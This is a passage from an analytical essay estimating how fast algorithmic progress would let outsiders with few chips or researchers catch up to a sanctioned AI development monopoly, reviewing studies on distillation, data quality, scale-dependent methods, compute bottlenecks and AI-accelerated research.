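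Reasoning models raise a further difficulty because they move part of the compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 60 million tokens, or word fragments, to complete the index's tests, while its predecessor produced 8.5 million. Scher estimates that the tests cost $38 with the new model and $3.40 with the old one, so higher running costs offset part of the saving in training.

Scher replied that teaching models to reason is a real improvement in method, as the transformer was. Scher added that running costs are usually too low to stop an attacker, and cited a study in which each successful software exploit cost about $24. The critic answered that the hardest tasks models can do cost much more, and that these are closer to what a dangerous project would attempt.

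Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, which suggests that developers are not merely shifting costs from training to use. Cheaper chips and stronger competition account for some of the fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes a study that tried to remove both influences and still found a threefold annual improvement from algorithms.

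Ho and Berg, whose work Ho cites in the Epoch AI review, estimated that reasoning improved the first reasoning models as much as ten times more training compute would have. Most of that gain came during the two and a half years covered by Scher's data. Spread evenly over that period, it accounts for a factor of 2.5 each year, so without it, an annual rate of 16 would be about 6. Whether compute requirements fall as fast over the next few years therefore depends partly on whether developers find another improvement of that size.

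### Why a monopoly faces the catch-up rate

The formula for T uses the catch-up rate because outsiders need only reach a fixed danger threshold. Frontier algorithmic progress matters more for forecasting the sanctioned project, but it is harder to measure. A direct comparison would require training a very large model with outdated methods, so researchers usually train small models with those methods and extrapolate.

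Distillation is one reason the two rates differ. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the ability of the larger model it was trained to imitate and needed only 3 per cent of the compute. All of this saving counts towards catch-up. But Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that distillation does not let a developer exceed the best existing models with the same compute, so it contributes little to frontier progress.

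Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. Scher considers this a mistake for anyone studying catch-up, because followers will normally learn from whatever models exist. The exclusion made little difference to the rate, which was 6 without the known distilled models and 5 with them. However, companies often do not say how they trained a model, so some distilled models probably remained after the exclusion.

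Distillation can bring outsiders only up to the level of the best model they can use. If the danger threshold is well above that level, they would have to make the remaining progress at a rate closer to the frontier's.

### How much of the progress comes from data?

An improvement of tenfold a year would imply a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart. In the Epoch AI review, Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain a gain that large, since the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explain a large part of it.

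Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Millidge points out that Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's was larger and included a great deal of synthetic text about mathematics, programming and other subjects that benchmarks cover. AI companies also pay experts to write questions and example answers, and Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, at around $1 billion each.

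Millidge admitted that this argument relied more on experience than on detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. This would show whether the new designs or the new data helped more.

Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*. They selected published model designs, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and public text collections to represent the years from 2019 to 2025. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the newest contained pages that a program had selected from a much larger part of the internet for their value in training. They trained small models with different combinations of design and text collection, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

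With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, the newest data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest design was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains partly overlapped, so models with both gained about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

Patel and Han give several reasons why this rate is so much lower than the usual threefold. Their largest runs used one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and some methods help only in larger models. They left out synthetic data, expert-written material and everything after pretraining. Quite different data might also have raised scores on a programming benchmark.

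The 12-fold gain may not carry over to large models either. Removing poor text helps a small model because it can learn only a limited amount. A large model can learn much more, and if developers filter too strictly, they have to train it on the same text many times. The experiment supports Millidge's view for small models trained on public text, but it cannot show how much of the progress at leading companies came from data.

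The role of data matters for a monopoly because outsiders can easily obtain only some of it. Anyone can download a public collection that others have already filtered, but outsiders would find it harder to get the expert-written material that companies keep to themselves. Gains from filtering must eventually slow, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages.

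### Which inventions made the difference?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual inventions. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the newer components saved less than half of the compute. All the tested changes together, including the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the dominant design before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

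The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower level that required more compute. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and amount of training text, contributed 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The combined gain was 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year.

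The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of this total on a logarithmic scale. The result depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data. The gain they set out to explain is 6.5 times as large as their total.

If the benefit of a method grows with scale, the measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs of equal compute, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

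In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that this distortion is small if developers compare new methods with recent ones every few months, as he thinks AI companies do. The distortion also cannot explain much of Scher's result, because developers had adopted the transformer and Chinchilla scaling before most of the models in Scher's data appeared. The rapid decline after 2023 must have other causes, most likely better data, distillation and reasoning.

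### Comparing the estimates

The low estimates mostly describe pretraining, and several stop in 2023 or use very small models. The high estimates include reasoning and distillation but rely on few models and uncertain compute figures. In the Epoch AI review, Ho's best guess, which counts improvements after pretraining, is a rate of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He also mentions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That simple comparison implies a rate between 2 and 5.

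A rate of 3 is too low as a central estimate for outsiders who can learn from existing models, because it leaves out most of the methods that have helped followers since 2023. A rate of 60 relies too heavily on a handful of models. Rates of 10 to 20 fit the recent evidence best, if outsiders have enough chips to keep finding and using better methods. The choice within this range matters fairly little, because the race-free period is less than a quarter shorter at a rate of 20 than at 10.

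| Estimate | Period | Method | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, image recognition | To 2022 | Scaling law fitted to about 100 models | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with effective parameters and data | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Experiments on single inventions, extrapolated to larger scale | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
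| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small models trained with old and new designs and data | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | To 2025 | Combined benchmarks, with k from Llama models | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression | To 2025 | Capability against compute and date | 20-fold | 2.8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | To 2025 | Median of lines at fixed capability | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
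| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Lines at fixed capability | 16-fold | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Lines at fixed capability | 57-fold | 2 months |
| Scher, forecast | 2026 | Judgement based on several studies | 20-fold | 2.8 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Recent years | Judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

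## Would outsiders with few chips keep finding better methods?

All the measured catch-up rates come from years when AI developers' computing power was growing. Under a monopoly, outsiders might have only a small stock of chips that never grew. Whether compute requirements would still fall tenfold a year for them depends on how much past progress came from growth in compute.

A shortage of chips could slow research in two ways. First, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Second, some of the best ideas are scale-dependent, meaning they help much more in large training runs, so a group that can do only small runs gains little from them and may never notice that they work. Both problems would mainly affect outsiders who have to make their own discoveries, since those who could learn the sanctioned project's methods would have less need to do research.

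### What past inventions cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

Some of the most important innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. One H100 running at half its rated speed could repeat them in a day. Repeating the experiments for FlashAttention, which speeds up the transformer's most expensive step by moving less data around the chip, would take the same H100 about two weeks. A quarter of the innovations required almost no training, because they perform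 the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only have to confirm that they run faster. Testing such a method can still take many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks his method exaggerates the effect of a cap, since researchers with less compute could design smaller experiments or run their hardware for longer.

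However, developing new methods is taking more compute. Among innovations that took a significant amount, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware as fast as 1,000 H100s.

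If each innovation took that much compute, it would matter a great deal how many chips outsiders had. A group with 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft, would need to run them at full speed for two years for one such innovation. A covert programme running 1,000 H100s at half speed would have enough compute for about 16 innovations a year if it used its chips for nothing else.

The trend may overstate how much compute research requires, because people with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they have to. Barnett found that the compute used for an innovation was correlated with the hardware available. But his figures leave out failed experiments, and they often leave out the later work of confirming that a method still helps in a large model, which can take far more compute than the original research. "Half of the innovations" is also a poor guide to how much progress would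 survive, because his count gives every innovation the same weight, while the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

### Methods that pay off only in large models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago, 2025) divides well-known innovations into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly in large models. It estimates from published results that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given performance 20- to 50-fold. It puts the reduction from *mixture of experts*, a design in which each word activates only part of the network, at 7- to 11-fold. Both help mainly in large models. The gains from methods that help at every scale were smaller, with a reduction factor of about 1.7 each for layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network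 in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order.

They also trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model and 1.8 times as efficient in the larger one. Two methods from the scale-dependent group lowered the smaller model's efficiency. Sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, halved it, and multi-query attention, which saves memory, cut it by a third. In the larger model, both came close to the baseline.

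Josephson (2025), a co-author of this work, drew a strong conclusion from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that scale-dependent methods accounted for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. Export controls on chips would therefore slow progress but probably wouldn't stop it.

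The experiments do not fully support this claim. Neither of the two scale-dependent methods beat the baseline at either model size, so their advantage in large models remained an extrapolation. The researchers could not test mixture of experts. The gain from the supposedly scale-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which does not fit the classification well.

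The transformer is even harder to reconcile with Josephson's conclusion, because its benefits grow with scale but its inventors needed very little compute. Sanderson and colleagues classify methods by the scale at which they give their full benefit, and they note that researchers may well discover a scale-dependent method in small experiments. A small group of outsiders could therefore find another invention as important as the transformer, provided it gave at least some advantage in models small enough for them to train.

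Many ideas work differently at small and large scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho also thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. Outsiders limited to small experiments could therefore adopt methods that work poorly at large scale and abandon others that would have worked well.

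Research on optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters, shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared eleven optimisers and found that the advantage of the best ones over AdamW, the usual choice, shrank to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion parameters. But Qiu, Chen and colleagues found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that three newer optimisers kept an advantage of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They had to adjust settings such as the learning rate correctly as the model grew, because otherwise the advantage quickly disappeared.

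Some methods that seem to fail at scale may therefore only need better settings. Outsiders who knew the right rules for adjusting those settings could learn more from small experiments, and Qiu and colleagues have published their rules. But neither study tested models larger than about 1.4 billion parameters, so the rules may not hold for the much larger models a dangerous project would probably train.

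### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their experiments imply that each time a transformer's training compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to match its performance. Much of the progress they reconstructed therefore came from larger training runs rather than new methods.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) used these results to estimate how much progress would remain without the growth in compute. When training runs grew as they actually did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, so the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every 7 months, close to the 8 months that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found. With every training run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency improved only 155-fold and the halving time was about 13 months. In terms of the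 catch-up rate, g falls from about 3.3 to 1.9.

Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so outsiders could expect it to continue only if they made another discovery as important. At still smaller scales, algorithms improved less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they improved perhaps 20-fold in about ten years for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than hardware improved.

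These figures are rough. Forethought used the first version of the paper, and Gundlach and colleagues have since lowered their estimate of the total gain between 2012 and 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. When they raised or lowered the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's curves by a quarter, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold.

The paper may understate how much the gain from mixture of experts depends on scale. It assumes a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward it, but no one has measured this effect well. Data filtering seems to help small models more, which would favour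 outsiders.

There is also some evidence against strong scale-dependence in recent years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the benefit of extra compute, measured by scores on a difficult knowledge and reasoning exam, had changed since 2022–2023. The estimates for later periods were all somewhat higher, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, but these results don't support the idea that new methods have recently changed the returns to compute as sharply as the transformer did.

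A halving time of 13 months at 10¹⁸ FLOP is therefore too pessimistic for many outsiders. One H100 performs 10¹⁸ FLOP in 17 minutes. A group with several thousand H100s could train at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, where the transformer and mixture of experts already give most of their known benefit. It would keep that benefit when its stock of chips stopped growing, and would miss only the additional gains from larger runs.

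Growing training runs also cannot explain Scher's high catch-up rates, because each new model on Scher's lines used less compute than the one before it. The developers of these models may still have needed a growing supply of chips to discover the methods that reduced the compute.

Forethought concludes that if most improvements depend on scale, a cap on training runs like MIRI's would hold for longer than a threefold annual decline in compute requirements suggests, and there would be less need to ban research. It also concludes that Plan A would have more trouble slowing algorithmic progress, because it lets training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. A crude first version of a scale-dependent method might be hard to distinguish from noise in a small model, but its advantage would be obvious in a very large one, and under Plan A outsiders could read about the method.

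### If experiments set the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie algorithmic progress directly to compute. They assume that methods improve according to this equation:

**dA/dt ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eˡ**

A is the efficiency of the best methods, so that A times training compute gives effective compute, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and l (the paper writes λ) describes how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute grows steadily, the equation settles into a simple pattern:

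**growth rate of A = (l/β) × growth rate of E**

If compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast. If compute stops growing, the rate of improvement declines towards zero, because ideas keep getting harder to find while the number of experiments each year stays the same. For outsiders with a fixed stock of chips, g would fall towards 1, and the simple formula for T would no longer apply because it treats g as constant.

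How quickly g would fall depends on β. Suppose a developer's methods are improving tenfold a year when its experimental compute stops growing. If β is 0.5, the equation gives a 100-fold gain after about 8 years, compared with 2 years at the original rate. If β is 1, the same gain takes 43 years. Whitfill and colleagues did not have to choose a value for β, because their forecasts depend only on the ratio of past growth in capability to past growth in compute.

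They applied the model to the *time horizon*, METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028, they forecast that models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 rather than 2029.

To test the theory, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the remaining variation. This supports the theory's link between training compute and capability, but it does not test the assumption that matters most for outsiders, which is that experimental compute is the main driver of better methods. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did many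 other things that might have contributed, including the number of AI researchers.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is disputable, and in an appendix they add researchers to the equation. In that version, methods keep improving when compute is fixed, as long as the research workforce keeps growing. The forecast for outsiders then depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments.

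### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists first took up this question to find out whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve themselves very quickly without more hardware. They often describe research with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function, a formula that economists also use for factories and whole economies:

**F = [γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ]¹ᐟᵖ, with p = (σ − 1)/σ**

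F is the effective amount of research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and γ sets the relative weight of compute. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is greater than 1, the two are substitutes, and enough additional researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is less than 1, they are complements, so extra researchers still help, but their contribution approaches a ceiling that only more chips can raise. If σ is 0, compute and labour are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

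Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Salaries rose sharply relative to the price of compute in those years, so if the companies could easily replace labour with compute, they should have moved towards more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

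But the companies were also training much larger models, so their researchers may have needed larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and large experiments would be almost perfect complements.

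The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries, and they assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. Any constant fraction would give the same result, but nobody knows whether the fraction was constant.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson discusses evidence from other industries, including a study of American manufacturing that estimated σ at about 0.7. If that held for AI research and both inputs had equal weight, unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could make progress only about six times faster than today. Davidson thinks this ceiling is implausibly low. He argues that very capable researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn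 more from small models, none of which has a close equivalent in a factory. He also notes that the industrial studies covered only modest changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and that they measured the effect of adding workers, while smarter workers might help more. He prefers a range for σ of about 0.83 to 1.

The table applies the same function to outsiders, assuming that they have a hundredth of the experimental compute behind today's progress, that compute and labour have equal weight, and that the pace of progress is proportional to F. The catch-up rates also assume that g would otherwise be 10.

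| σ | Origin of the value | Pace with as many researchers as today | Resulting g | Highest possible pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, total compute | 35% of today's | 2.3 | No limit |
| 1 | Upper end of Davidson's range | 10% | 1.3 | No limit |
| 0.83 | Lower end of Davidson's range | 6% | 1.15 | 32% |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 4% | 1.1 | 6% |
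| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | 1% | 1.02 | 1% |

Every value of σ in the table implies a large slowdown, including the one that makes compute and labour good substitutes. Davidson's arguments against a compute bottleneck apply to a company that keeps all of its chips and gains a vast number of AI researchers, so they give less reason to expect continued progress from outsiders, who lose most of their chips and gain no researchers.

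The lowest figures are nevertheless too pessimistic about outsiders, because they rest on the assumption that outsiders must run experiments as large as those of today's leading companies. Outsiders' methods only have to work in the models they will train themselves. Whitfill and Wu count large experiments by dividing a developer's research compute by its training compute. A group with a hundredth of both can run just as many experiments at the scale of its own final training run. If this ratio is what matters, a small stock of chips need not slow the discovery of methods that work at a small scale, and Barnett's finding that many useful methods came from experiments that used little compute is easier to explain.

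Davidson argues that a fixed stock of chips can support a growing number of useful experiments, because when methods become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near the size of the largest runs has fallen over the past decade without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress. Josephson replied that leading laboratories now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be large enough to reveal benefits that depend on scale. If he is right, an outsider with a thousand chips could do much of this work, but one with 16 could not.

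Later models of AI research have not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out to focus on how AI labour replaces human labour.

### The catch-up rate outside a monopoly

The next table shows how long outsiders would take to close a 100-fold gap in compute under the different views. The last two rows assume that outsiders start with as much experimental compute as supports the current rate of progress, so a group that had lost most of its chips would take longer.

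| Basis for the estimate | g | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap experiments are enough, and recent progress continues | 10 | 2 |
| Forethought, runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 | 7 |
| Patel and Han, small models at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.35 | 15 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, if β = 0.5 | 10 at first, then falling | 8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, if β = 1 | 10 at first, then falling | 43 |

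For outsiders who have a few thousand chips and must make their own discoveries, an annual rate between 1.5 and 5 seems more reasonable than the 10 to 20 that fits recent followers. The lower figure is close to what Patel and Han measured in small models. The upper figure multiplies Forethought's 1.9 by the 2.5-fold annual gain that reasoning brought between 2023 and 2025. This assumes that outsiders find an equally valuable method to apply after a model has been trained to predict text. At these rates, a 100-fold gap would last between 3 and 11 years. This range is a judgement based on thin evidence, because nobody has observed a capable research community whose compute stopped growing.

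The rate would probably not be constant either. When a monopoly began, outsiders would have a backlog of published methods they had not yet combined or applied to their own models. Working through it would take few large experiments, so their compute requirements could keep falling at roughly the recent rate for a year or two before the shortage of chips began to slow the decline.

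## Does progress outside depend on a small number of researchers?

A sanctioned project would draw away researchers as well as chips. It could offer the leading AI scientists high pay, far more computing power than anyone else had, and the only legal way to work at the frontier. Outsiders might then improve their methods more slowly than their chips alone would allow. This would happen only if a few people make most of the important advances, those people join the project or give up AI research, and others cannot replace them. AI systems now do some of this research, so they could be among the replacements.

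### How concentrated is the work?

Some of the most valuable inventions came from small teams. The paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, and the Chinchilla scaling paper had 22. These two methods account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023. But another team might have made either discovery a little later. Once the papers were published, developers could use the methods without hiring the inventors, so outsiders need inventors only for methods that nobody has published.

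Building a complete model takes many more people. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Thirty-one of them worked on all five. The R1 paper named 18 of its 194 contributors as "core", and an earlier paper named 4 of its 39. All four were core contributors again on R1.

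DeepSeek therefore seems to have a stable leading group of a few dozen people. But the lists include staff who labelled data or handled business and legal compliance (about a quarter of those credited on DeepSeek-V3), which makes the research look more concentrated than it was. A list of core contributors also doesn't show who else could have led the work.

Citation counts suggest that OpenAI relies more than DeepSeek on a few star researchers. The 265 authors listed for o1 had an average of 4,403 citations each but a median of only 338. DeepSeek's 31 constant contributors averaged 1,554, with a median of 501. Zegart and Johnston conclude that experience is more evenly spread at DeepSeek, but they compare DeepSeek's core with OpenAI's whole team. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249. Citations are also a poor guide to skill at training large models, because companies leave much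 of that work unpublished.

### Can a home-trained team approach the frontier?

DeepSeek is a partial test of whether other people can replace the established leaders. R1 nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks, and 111 of the 201 DeepSeek authors whose careers Zegart and Johnston could trace had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Zegart and Johnston added two newer papers in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, June 2026), which brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 (53.5 per cent) had never studied or worked outside China.

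The core group of 31 people who worked on every paper looks less home-grown. Only ten had purely Chinese careers, so up to two thirds had some experience abroad. The 80 authors who had spent time at American institutions were, as a group, the most cited, with an average of 4,108 citations. Many of the American stays were short, though, and 31 of the 49 in the 2025 data lasted a single year.

These career records come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, which lists a children's hospital and a pharmaceutical company among the employers of DeepSeek's authors. OpenAlex has probably confused some people who share a name. Such mistakes add foreign affiliations more often than they remove them, so the true share of home-trained staff may be higher.

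*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot, as a near-frontier model, so DeepSeek is not an isolated case. These companies show that an able team can follow the leaders closely without employing their staff, but not that an outsider could get as far without leaders to follow. The most inventive researchers would matter more to such an outsider.

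### Would the best researchers join?

The Hoover Institution found that 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries had ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned to China, and those who stayed longer were no more likely to remain. In the earlier data, only 7 of the 49 authors with American experience had moved from China to the United States and stayed.

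A project run by the United States alone would therefore have trouble hiring away most of the researchers in China's laboratories. But these researchers were choosing among ordinary jobs, and might respond differently to an offer from the only organisation allowed to build frontier AI. If China joined the monopoly, as MIRI's draft and Plan A assume, its government could employ most of DeepSeek's staff in the authorised project or forbid them to continue their work. Which states belong to the monopoly probably matters more than how much it pays researchers.

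No project could employ every AI researcher. OpenAI's contributor list for o1 and DeepSeek's seven papers name about 620 people between them, and a covert group as large as DeepSeek's core would need only one in twenty of those. Most researchers the project turned away would presumably find legal work, such as applying existing models in medicine or industry. Many could keep their present jobs under Plan A, but MIRI's draft would make much of their work illegal. They would still know how to do that work, and a wealthy outsider would need to recruit only a few of them.

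Recruiting researchers would do even less to stop a member state from running a secret programme, because the state could assign its own experts to it. Staff who left the sanctioned project could also take its methods with them.

The effect would also weaken with time. DeepSeek's papers gained 133 authors in about a year, even though the researchers who counted them had tightened their criteria. If a monopoly lasted ten years, outsiders could recruit people who were still in school when it began.

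### AI systems that speed up research

The most detailed outside study of AI's contribution to AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

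The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

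METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It did so because the evidence might help other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back.

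Twice the progress implies a still larger increase in what researchers get done, because AI speeds up their work but does not give them more chips. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher, quotes a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk:

**speed-up of research = L⁰·⁵⁵ × K⁰·⁴⁵**

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In the formula, L is the factor by which researchers work faster and K is the factor by which compute grows. If compute has not grown (K = 1), progress at 1.7 times the speed gives an L of about 2.6.

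Kwa had reached a similar figure in July by a different method. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of their time and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would have risen by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa warns that AI may write longer code for the same job, and that people may now write programs of little value because doing so takes little effort.

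*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a much larger increase. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She notes that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress through methods alone requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the square of that figure. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find brings her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

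Such reports deserve some suspicion. In a METR experiment from early 2025 that Kwa describes, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. The tools are much better now, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, but people may still misjudge the benefit.

Cotra's tenfold increase means that each researcher works ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If she is right, access to strong models could matter more to a developer than recruitment.

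### People still direct the work

AI has not yet replaced the people who decide what research to do. Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Human experts might remain indispensable for skills such as choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI programmer did all the coding in both cases. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The researchers recruited 24 experts, and at least two tried each task.

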